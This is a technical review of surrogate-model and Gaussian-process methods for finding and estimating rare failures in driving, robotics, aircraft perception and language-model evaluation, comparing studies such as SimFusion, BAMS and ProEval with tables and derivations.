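In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in a fast and a slow simulator, using two automated driving systems. The fast simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles and simplified the vehicle's motion, which made them 1.8 to 4 times faster. The fast and slow simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all the matching results were passes. The fast simulators reproduced only 11% of the slow simulator's failures for one system and 25% for the other. Only 6.5% and 9.3% of the failures in the fast simulators also occurred in the slow ones.

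The lower figure is below the overall failure rate, since the published percentages imply that about 15% of all the scenarios in that comparison failed in the high-fidelity simulator. Scenarios that failed in the low-fidelity simulator were therefore less likely than average to fail in the high-fidelity one. A surrogate that treated the low-fidelity results as a slightly noisy version of the high-fidelity ones would have directed the search toward the wrong scenarios.

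SimFusion instead trains a classifier to predict when the simulators will agree, and uses the one that needs less compute only in those cases. Sorokin and colleagues compared it with a compute-heavy simulator alone and with a surrogate that predicts the score. All three methods used the same evolutionary search, and the table shows averages over six runs. "Coverage" is the share of known clusters of similar failures that a method found.

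| Scenario | Failures: SimFusion | Failures: surrogate | Failures: expensive simulator alone | Coverage: SimFusion | Coverage: surrogate | Coverage: expensive simulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 247 | 164 | 76 | 94% | 11% | 60% |
| Car cutting in | 177 | 88 | 129 | 100% | 17% | 83% |
| Motorway lane change | 44 | 37 | 16 | 88% | 55% | 77% |

The surrogate found more failures than the compute-heavy simulator alone in two of the three scenarios, but fewer kinds of failure in all three. On the pedestrian crossing, it found twice as many failures but less than a fifth as many kinds. A raw count of failures can therefore favor a search that keeps finding the same bug. Sorokin and colleagues tried several types of surrogate, including Gaussian processes, random forests and neural networks, so this is weak evidence about Gaussian processes in particular.

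SimFusion also misses some failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and had not been run in the slower one. When they ran them in the slower one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed.

A simple formula shows how much a cheap simulator can contribute. Suppose we want the average expensive score in some area and have $n$ pairs of results plus $k$ extra results from the cheap simulator. If the two scores have correlation $\rho$, the best linear correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

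$$1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2$$

Even with unlimited cheap tests, a correlation of 0.5 removes at most 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 removes about 2%. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly these correlations in two tasks, calculated with a surrogate's predictions in place of the expensive scores. In the driving task, where the correlation was about 0.15, using the cheap results slightly lowered the share of tests that failed, from 35% to 32%, although it made the severe failures more varied. In the perception task, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the cheap results raised the share of tests that failed from 17% to 24%.

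### Driving, grasping and walking

Parashar and colleagues also compared their method with BAMS, which makes their study one of the few independent tests of a Gaussian-process search on autonomous systems. Their own surrogate is usually a neural network with uncertainty estimates. It combines predicted severity with a term that favours scenarios unlike those already tested. Three of the tasks were:

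| Task | Inputs | Cheap test | Expensive test | Expensive tests per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving planner (nuPlan) | 384 | Playback of a recording | Simulation in which the planner's actions change what happens | 170 | 4 |
| Robot arm picking up a can (SIMPLER) | 19 | Rendered simulator | Simulator with different visuals and more visual noise | 70 | 3 |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 3 | Physics simulator | Real robot | 30 | 2 |

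With the four-legged robot, BAMS was competitive with Parashar and colleagues' own method near the failure threshold. They counted a test as a failure when the average tracking error exceeded 0.7. About 50% of the tests BAMS chose failed, compared with 60% of those their method chose. The error exceeded 0.8 in 30% of tests for both methods, and it exceeded 1.0 in 20% of their method's tests and none of BAMS's.

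We would expect this from how BAMS chooses tests. Once the surrogate predicts with high confidence that an area fails, a test deeper inside it does not reduce the uncertainty about pass or fail, so BAMS does not seek out the worst failure there. This is sensible for estimating $p$ but a drawback for finding severe accidents. However, the size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only two runs of 30 tests each.

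On the driving task, BAMS had 384 inputs, whereas Sinha and colleagues had designed it around embeddings compressed to 12 numbers. About 27% of its tests produced failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random testing and up to 32% for the new method. Parashar and colleagues say that BAMS's performance degraded because Gaussian processes scale poorly to so many inputs, though it still seems to have done slightly better than random testing. The new method also had only a modest advantage on this task, finding about 1.4 times as many failures as random testing.

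The robot arm used RT-1x, a learned policy that follows instructions in words. The inputs included the positions of the can, the distracting objects and the camera, and each test returned only success or failure. Visual clutter was the main cause of failed grasps. A Gaussian-process baseline assumed that failures in the faster simulator would also occur in the slower one, so it missed failures that occurred only in the slower one. Without its diversity term, the new method did no better than random testing, because it relied too heavily on the few failures in its first ten tests.

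The fourth task compared a vision system's performance on real street images and on synthetic copies of them. Parashar and colleagues used this task to test versions of their method. Removing the term that encourages variety increased the share of tests with moderate failures from 24% to about 31%, but made those failures much more alike.

Failures were common in these experiments. When more than a fifth of random driving tests fail, about 350 random tests are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 10%. The study therefore compares how well methods find varied and severe failures when failures are common, not how well they find a failure that occurs once in ten thousand tests.

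Nearly all the Gaussian processes in this field use stationary kernels. Moss et al. and Sinha et al. used Matérn kernels. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) models time to collision with a squared-exponential kernel, the kernel most prone to understating uncertainty far from the tests. *AutoODD* (2025) cites further Gaussian-process searches for failures in controllers, traffic simulations and groups of drones. The centreline tracker is the only learned system here that researchers tested with a non-stationary surrogate, and they did not compare it with a stationary one. It is therefore unclear whether the gains from non-stationary surrogates on wing sections and mathematical functions carry over to learned systems.

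### A guaranteed bound costs many tests

A certification authority may want an upper limit on $p$ that holds even if the surrogate is wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide one. A Gaussian process fitted to pass/fail labels first outlines the likely failure region. The tester then draws $N$ new tests, choosing each from that region with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise from the operating distribution. No test can have a weight above $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\bar Z$ is the average weighted failure count and $V$ is its sample variance, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

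$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

A poor surrogate makes this bound looser but not invalid. In a simulated quadrotor with 12 inputs, the Gaussian process missed some of the failures. With a million tests, the method still gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary random testing and a true value of about 0.0137. The improvement was clearer for a simulated cruise control system with a failure probability of 0.00845, where the bound converged much faster. Neither controller was learned, but the mathematics also applies to learned controllers.

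The last term makes the bound impractical for slow simulators. With 500 tests, 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.15$, that term alone is about 0.02. By comparison, 500 random tests without a failure would show with the same confidence that $p$ is below 0.006. Reducing the last term to 0.0001 would take about 100,000 tests. The guarantee is therefore practical only for fast simulators, and the searches that use a few hundred tests have no comparable guarantee.

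DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that even this guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough, the operating distribution is appropriate and the tests meet the statistical conditions behind the bound.

### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

None of the aircraft studies checked its simulated failures on a real aircraft. Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of inputs that are safe to fly, testing them in the air and comparing the results with the simulator's. If 30 randomly chosen flights all matched, we could be 95% confident that the simulator and reality disagree on less than about 10% of safe approaches. That would be useful, but even a 1% disagreement rate would exceed the estimated failure probability. The flights would also provide no direct evidence about approaches too dangerous to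 fly.

The disagreements between driving simulators suggest that this gap may matter most for failures. Two simulators can agree on most scenarios, because most are easy, and still share few failures. Developers should therefore treat a simulated failure as a lead to investigate, and not take a simulated pass as proof of safety.

Some simulated failures have nothing to do with the learned component. In He and colleagues' brightness and contrast experiments on the centreline system, one run failed because the aircraft ran out of fuel. A surrogate fitted to that result would have predicted a higher risk at nearby camera settings. Tests on hardware can have the same problem. In Parashar and colleagues' experiments, the four-legged robot often failed because its obstacle avoidance stopped it as it approached the cardboard boxes around the test area. The real robot also ran the manufacturer's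 controller, while the simulated one ran a learned policy, so the comparison mixes differences in physics and software. Someone has to inspect the failures before drawing conclusions from the map.

### How the operating distribution fixes the probability

Suppose a runway detector misses every runway when the glide slope is above 4.26 degrees and never misses one below that. If the angles are centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, as in the study, the detector's failure probability is about 0.0059, close to the estimate for the real detector. The table shows how this probability changes when only the assumed standard deviation changes.

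| Standard deviation of glide slope | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 degrees | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.0059 |
| 0.6 degrees | 0.018 |

A change of a tenth of a degree multiplies the estimate by 3 or divides it by 7, even though the detector and its failure boundary stay the same. This effect is much larger than the 10% errors that the choice of acquisition function or kernel is meant to reduce. Moss and colleagues chose their distribution by judgement. They emphasise that the estimate depends heavily on it and recommend learning it from flight data.

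Sinha and colleagues base their distribution on recordings rather than an invented bell curve, but the recordings cover only the roads and conditions in which the cars have already driven. A company that expands to a snowy city would need a new distribution. Dietrich and colleagues assume that all starting conditions in a chosen set are equally likely, so their cruise-control failure probability of 0.00845 is the share of that set that fails.

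Once a surrogate has mapped the failure boundary, the engineer can reweight its predictions under a new operating distribution without running another test. This works only if the search also tested the inputs that the new distribution makes common. If the search concentrated on glide slopes near 3 degrees, the surrogate may locate the boundary precisely there and still be unreliable for an airport where aircraft normally descend at 5.5 degrees.

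## Can it be used on language models and other systems with high-dimensional inputs?

Two or three scenario parameters can describe a runway approach, but not a prompt or a photograph. Testers can turn a prompt or photograph into an embedding, which commonly has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The formulas for a Gaussian process still work in that many dimensions, but random inputs are so far apart that testing one gives almost no information about another's score.

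### Why dimension hurts

Two inputs drawn at random from a $d$-dimensional unit cube have a squared difference that averages 1/6 in each dimension, so the squared distance between them averages $d/6$ and the typical distance is $\sqrt{d/6}$. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 1, the correlation at that distance is $e^{-d/12}$.

| Inputs $d$ | Typical distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
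| 2 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.0002 |
| 384 | 8.0 | about $10^{-14}$ |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | about $10^{-111}$ |

The fourth row matches the driving task on which BAMS did only slightly better than random testing. Distances between random inputs also become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. With 384 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs lie between 7.5 and 8.5 apart, and the nearest of 1,000 random tests is typically 7.2 away from a new input. No test is then close enough to inform the surrogate's prediction, so it predicts the prior mean with the prior standard deviation.

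With a zero prior mean, the search has no basis for choosing one untested input over another. A mean fitted to passing tests can be worse. Suppose the scores are roughly normal and $p$ is 0.00014, which puts the failure threshold 3.6 standard deviations below the average score. A surrogate that predicts the average everywhere, with the overall spread as its error bar, has $U = 3.6$ at every input. That is above the AK-MCS stopping threshold of 2, so the search would stop at once and classify every input as passing. The same would happen with any $p$ below about 0.02.

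In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) saw this outcome on a simulated diffusion problem with 100 inputs and a true $p$ of 0.000139. AK-MCS met its stopping rule after the 220 initial tests and predicted no failures.

Fitting the length-scale may not help the surrogate. When all the correlations are practically zero, they stay that way after a small change in the length-scale, so the likelihood is flat and the optimiser has no slope to follow. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) drew functions with 1,000 inputs and a length-scale of 0.5, and fitted surrogates to ten random tests. The fitted length-scale always stayed at its starting value of 0.69. Acquisition functions can go flat for the same reason, and a gradient search then stops where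 it started.

### Longer length-scales, projections and sums

Most research on this problem comes from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a surrogate to look for the input with the best score. The simplest remedy from that field is to let the length-scale $\ell$ grow with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If $\ell = c\sqrt{d}$, the correlation between two typical inputs is $e^{-1/(12c^2)}$ for any $d$.

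Hvarfner and colleagues popularised this in 2024 as a prior on the length-scale. *ALABI* (Birky and Barnes, 2026) uses a version of it to fit scientific models with up to 64 inputs, in which $\ln \ell$ is normal with mean $2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln d$ and standard deviation 1. The median length-scale is about $7.4\sqrt{d}$, at which the function's values at two typical inputs have a correlation of 0.998. Functions that smooth are close to linear across the whole cube.

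According to *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025), increasing the length scales faster than $\sqrt{d}$ would leave only constant functions. The paper takes the idea of longer length scales to its limit with a modified linear kernel, which performs about as well as the most sophisticated methods at optimisation.

In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) ran the leading methods 20 times each on six problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, mostly with 1,000 tests per run. They found no compelling evidence that neural networks or other complex surrogates beat a plain Gaussian process with the $\sqrt{d}$ prior. They also warn that the ranking depends on the problems, since a different method won on each of three synthetic functions. Even a Gaussian process with one length-scale per input may have too many parameters. In *Isotropic Gaussian Processes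 Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) often got better results with a single shared length-scale when they had fewer tests than inputs, including on functions that varied faster in some directions than in others.

I would be careful about carrying these results over to failure boundaries.

 

An optimiser needs only one good input, and it can find one even with a poor surrogate by making small changes to the best input so far. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that at around 1,000 dimensions, optimisers succeed because of this kind of local search and not because the surrogate fits well. Doumont and colleagues partly disagree, because removing the local steps did not hurt the plain Gaussian process on their problems. Estimating $p$ requires a surrogate with the right sign across the operating distribution, and neither study measured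 this. A nearly linear surrogate also has a nearly flat failure boundary, so it handles several failure regions poorly, as the first-order reliability method does.

**Projections** reduce the number of inputs to the kernel. They work if the score depends on only a few combinations of the original inputs, as when Sinha and colleagues compressed their driving scenes. The surrogate cannot represent a failure that depends on something the projection discards.

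**Additive kernels** assume that the score is a sum of functions of single inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{s^2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\exp\left(-\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

With an additive kernel and a length-scale of 1, two random points have an average correlation of about 0.92 however large $d$ is, because they are never far apart in any single dimension. However, the model leaves out interactions. Suppose a robot copes when both wheels are on ice or both are on dry ground, but spins when only one is on ice. If the score is a sum of one term per wheel, the two safe cases must have the same total score as the two failing cases. But safe cases have positive scores and failing cases don't, so no additive score fits. Adding terms for pairs of dimensions fixes this, but 384 dimensions have 73,536 pairs.

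### Neural surrogates for rare failures

Systems with more inputs usually need more tests. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so going from 100 tests to 10,000 multiplies it by a million. Neural networks avoid this cubic growth, but an ordinary network doesn't provide error bars to guide the search.

Gao and Karniadakis work without error bars. Their network first compresses 100 inputs to 10 numbers, then predicts the score from those. After 512 initial tests drawn from the operating distribution, each round works as follows:

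1. Draw 10,000 candidates from a sampling density that favours likely failures.
2. Pick 70 of them, one at a time, that have predicted scores near zero and lie far from earlier tests in the 10-number space.
3. Test them, retrain the network and move the sampling density closer to the predicted failures.

The final estimate uses importance sampling with the network's labels. The table gives average estimates over 50 runs on three physics simulations with 100 inputs each. The last column gives the results when the method picked its 70 candidates at random.

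| Simulation | Reference $p$ | Chosen tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.000139 | 0.000135 | 0.000109 |
| Heating by a random source | 0.000059 | 0.000059 | 0.000022 |
| Heat conduction | 0.000076 | 0.000076 | 0.000044 |

These failures are rare and the estimates are good, but the saving is smaller than it looks. Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 tests per run, compared with about 4,200 for importance sampling without a surrogate. Their figure spreads the 512 initial tests over all 50 runs. An engineer who runs the method once needs about 722 tests, so the saving is sixfold, not nineteenfold. Sharing the initial tests also hides how much the results would vary if each run had its own.

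The diffusion problem is also easier than its 100 inputs suggest. Solving its equation by hand gives a score of $0.535 - \int_0^1 (1-z)/a(z)\,dz$, where $a(z)$ is the diffusion coefficient at position $z$. The coefficient varies by only about 10%, so the score is nearly linear in the inputs. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel would have had 101 coefficients to learn from AK-MCS's 220 tests, and would probably have located the boundary. AK-MCS seems to have failed more because its kernel was badly suited to the problem than because of a limit on Gaussian processes.

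### Do similar inputs fail together?

All these remedies assume that nearby inputs have similar scores, but for raw images, distance can be a bad guide to how much scores differ. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers. If each is scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every number by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of 3.8, while painting a white square of 20 by 20 pixels on a black background moves it 35. Yet an attacker can design an invisible change of the first kind that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, while the square may do no harm. A length-scale short enough to separate the original image from the attacker's version would leave almost all other images uncorrelated.

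Prompts have a similar problem. Changing one number in an arithmetic question, or adding the word "not", may barely move the prompt's embedding but still determine whether a model answers correctly. Suppose two prompts lie a tenth of a length-scale apart, and one scores +1 and the other −1. Under a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance, their scores differ by 20 standard deviations. The fit can shorten the length-scale until the prompts are unrelated, or it can treat the difference as noise. If it treats the difference as noise, the surrogate estimates how often prompts of a certain kind fail, which can still be useful, but it no longer locates a failure boundary.

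### ProEval

Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied Gaussian processes to language models in *ProEval*. They coded each answer as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Subtracting this label from a threshold $\lambda$ gives a score $g$ that follows the usual convention. They tested 16 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen on nine benchmarks of reasoning, legal knowledge, image understanding and safety judgements. All three versions of their surrogate learn from results that other models have already produced.

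The **raw embeddings** method applies a Matérn kernel to a standard text embedding of the prompt. The embedding has 3,072 dimensions, but the runs appear to have used only 16 numbers computed from it.

**Tuned embeddings** are standard embeddings passed through a small neural network before the Matérn kernel is applied, which is a form of deep kernel learning. Huang and colleagues train the network on other models' results before testing the new model.

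**Score features** ignore the wording and describe each question by how $N$ earlier models did on it. If model $i$ got label $y_i(x)$ on question $x$ and $\bar y(x)$ is the average label, the prior mean is $\bar y(x)$ and the kernel is the covariance across models:

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i(x)-\bar y(x)\right]\left[y_i(x')-\bar y(x')\right]$$

This is a non-stationary linear kernel on the features. Suppose that, of four earlier models, the first two failed question A and the other two passed it, and each model had the same result on question B. Each had the opposite result on question C, and all four passed question D. If a new model fails A, a noise-free surrogate predicts that it will fail B and pass C.

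Question D has zero prior variance, so no result can change the prediction that the new model will pass it. The surrogate will therefore always wrongly predict a pass on a question that the new model fails but every earlier model passed. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried about new kinds of failure.

### Estimating the failure rate

ProEval estimates a model's average failure rate by averaging the predicted labels over the whole benchmark. It chooses each test to reduce the variance of that estimate as much as possible. The table shows the absolute error for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 tests.

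| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Score features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety) | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.253 | 0.067 |
| DIVE (image safety) | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| GQA (images) | 0.052 | 0.177 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| MMLU (law) | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
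| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| ToxicChat (toxicity) | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.002 |

Score features did best on all nine benchmarks. Tuned embeddings beat raw ones on seven, but raw embeddings are a weak baseline for judging a learned warping because they did worse than random sampling on seven benchmarks.

The pattern also doesn't hold for the other 15 models. In a count across the published tables, tuned embeddings beat raw ones in only 56 of 131 cases. Score features beat raw embeddings in 72 cases, tied in 11 and lost in 48.

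The prior means may explain the difference, because the starting guess matters a great deal with so few tests. Huang and colleagues write that the raw version takes its prior mean from other models' results. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its errors in the main runs are identical to those in an experiment with a neutral prior mean, on all seven benchmarks that experiment covers. If the main runs for that model also used a neutral prior mean, the raw version had an unusually poor starting guess for it. The tuned version gets its prior mean from its network, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the warping.

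The quality of the embedding mattered too. With 50 tests on StrategyQA, the error ranged from 0.043 to 0.090 across four standard embedding models. It differed even between the two models with 3,072 dimensions, which got 0.043 and 0.065.

Huang and colleagues also tried Gaussian-process classification with Laplace's method. Its errors were 0.165 on StrategyQA and 0.052 on SVAMP, far above those of the tuned regression model. Laplace's method makes overly cautious predictions, and averaging them over a benchmark where most answers are right would overestimate the failure rate. This may explain the large errors, but Huang and colleagues say the comparison needs more work.

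Unsuitable source models can make estimates less accurate than random sampling. On GSM8K, the worst pair of source models gave errors up to 100 times those of the best pair. When the model under test was Gemma 3 12B, which makes different mistakes from most of the others, score features gave an error of 0.298 on GSM8K, compared with 0.063 for random sampling. ProEval groups models by their results on other benchmarks and is meant to give no estimate when a model's group has fewer than three members. Its theoretical guarantee is of little help, because the error bound is informative only when there are more source models than benchmark questions.

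ProEval often reaches an error of one percentage point with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than the baselines. This target is too loose for rare failures, because an estimator that always returned zero would meet it whenever $p$ was below 1%. The failure rates in these tests were above 1%. On some benchmarks the random baselines found no failures in any run, so their error equals the true failure rate. The lowest of these rates is 2.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash on SVAMP.

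### Finding and generating failures

To find failures, ProEval keeps the questions with $\mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x) \le 0$, where $\beta$ sets how uncertain a candidate may be, and tests the one with the largest variance. Huang and colleagues call this *superlevel-set sampling*. This method can only find failures already in the benchmark, so two extensions use a language model to write new questions. The first gives the model the highest-ranked questions and asks for a harder one with the same features. The second also picks a topic, favouring those that have produced failures or have rarely been tried, and asks the model to carry the difficulty over to that topic.

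The experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions written by Gemini 3 Pro, in 10 runs of 100 tests each. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions cover topics with how spread out their embeddings are, and the highest possible score is 0.75.

| Method | StrategyQA: failures | StrategyQA: diversity | GSM8K: failures | GSM8K: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random benchmark questions | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
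| Surrogate search, raw | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Surrogate search, tuned | 46.0% | 0.51 | 28.0% | 0.58 |
| Generation without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generation from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generation from surrogate's examples, raw | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| Generation from surrogate's examples, tuned | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.72 |
| Same with chosen topics, raw | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |
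| Same with chosen topics, tuned | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.73 |

The fairest test of the surrogate compares generation from its examples with generation from random ones, because both use the same instructions. With raw embeddings, the surrogate's examples raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on StrategyQA and from 6.3% to 27.7% on GSM8K. Choosing topics was less reliable. On StrategyQA with raw embeddings, it found fewer failures than unguided generation. The learned warping again did not help, as tuned embeddings found fewer failures than raw ones in five of the six comparisons.

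The advantage over unguided generation held for stronger models. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of StrategyQA-style questions from the tuned version with chosen topics, compared with 5.1% of unguided ones. These percentages don't estimate $p$, because the questions no longer come from any operating distribution.

Some of the failures may also be due to faulty questions. In a check of 80 generated questions, Gemini 3 Pro's own answer was wrong for 8. One published "failure" is a question about splitting 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, which is impossible with whole jelly beans.

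The surrogate found failures in fewer tests than random testing did, but the failures in these experiments were not rare. Random questions produced a failure after about 9 tests on StrategyQA and 12 on GSM8K.

### Testing language models without Gaussian processes

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second language model as the surrogate. They show it a few labelled examples and don't update it afterwards. The surrogate predicts the tested model's loss on each input. The method then samples inputs with probability proportional to the predicted loss and reweights the results. The reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, which is an advantage over ProEval.

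On text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters and up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32%. With random testing, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so this reduction is equivalent to running about 1.5 times as many tests. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter model. One combination performed poorly because the dataset contained many wrong labels, which a search for surprising results tends to select. The study estimates average loss and reports no failure rates, so it provides no evidence about rare failures.

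Other researchers study rare outputs with different methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers outputs of small language models whose probabilities are too low to estimate by random sampling. One approach searches for inputs that produce the output and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the numbers from which it picks the next token, and extrapolates into the tail. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, and both worked better than random sampling.

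*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chance that a particular token gets the largest logit by multiplying conditional probabilities, much as subset simulation does. The gap between that token's logit and the largest one shows how close the token came to ranking first, so the tester has a graded score even when the model never outputs it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that each prompt elicits an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast behaviours too rare to appear in a small test. A developer can use this to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use, but not to work out which prompts cause it.
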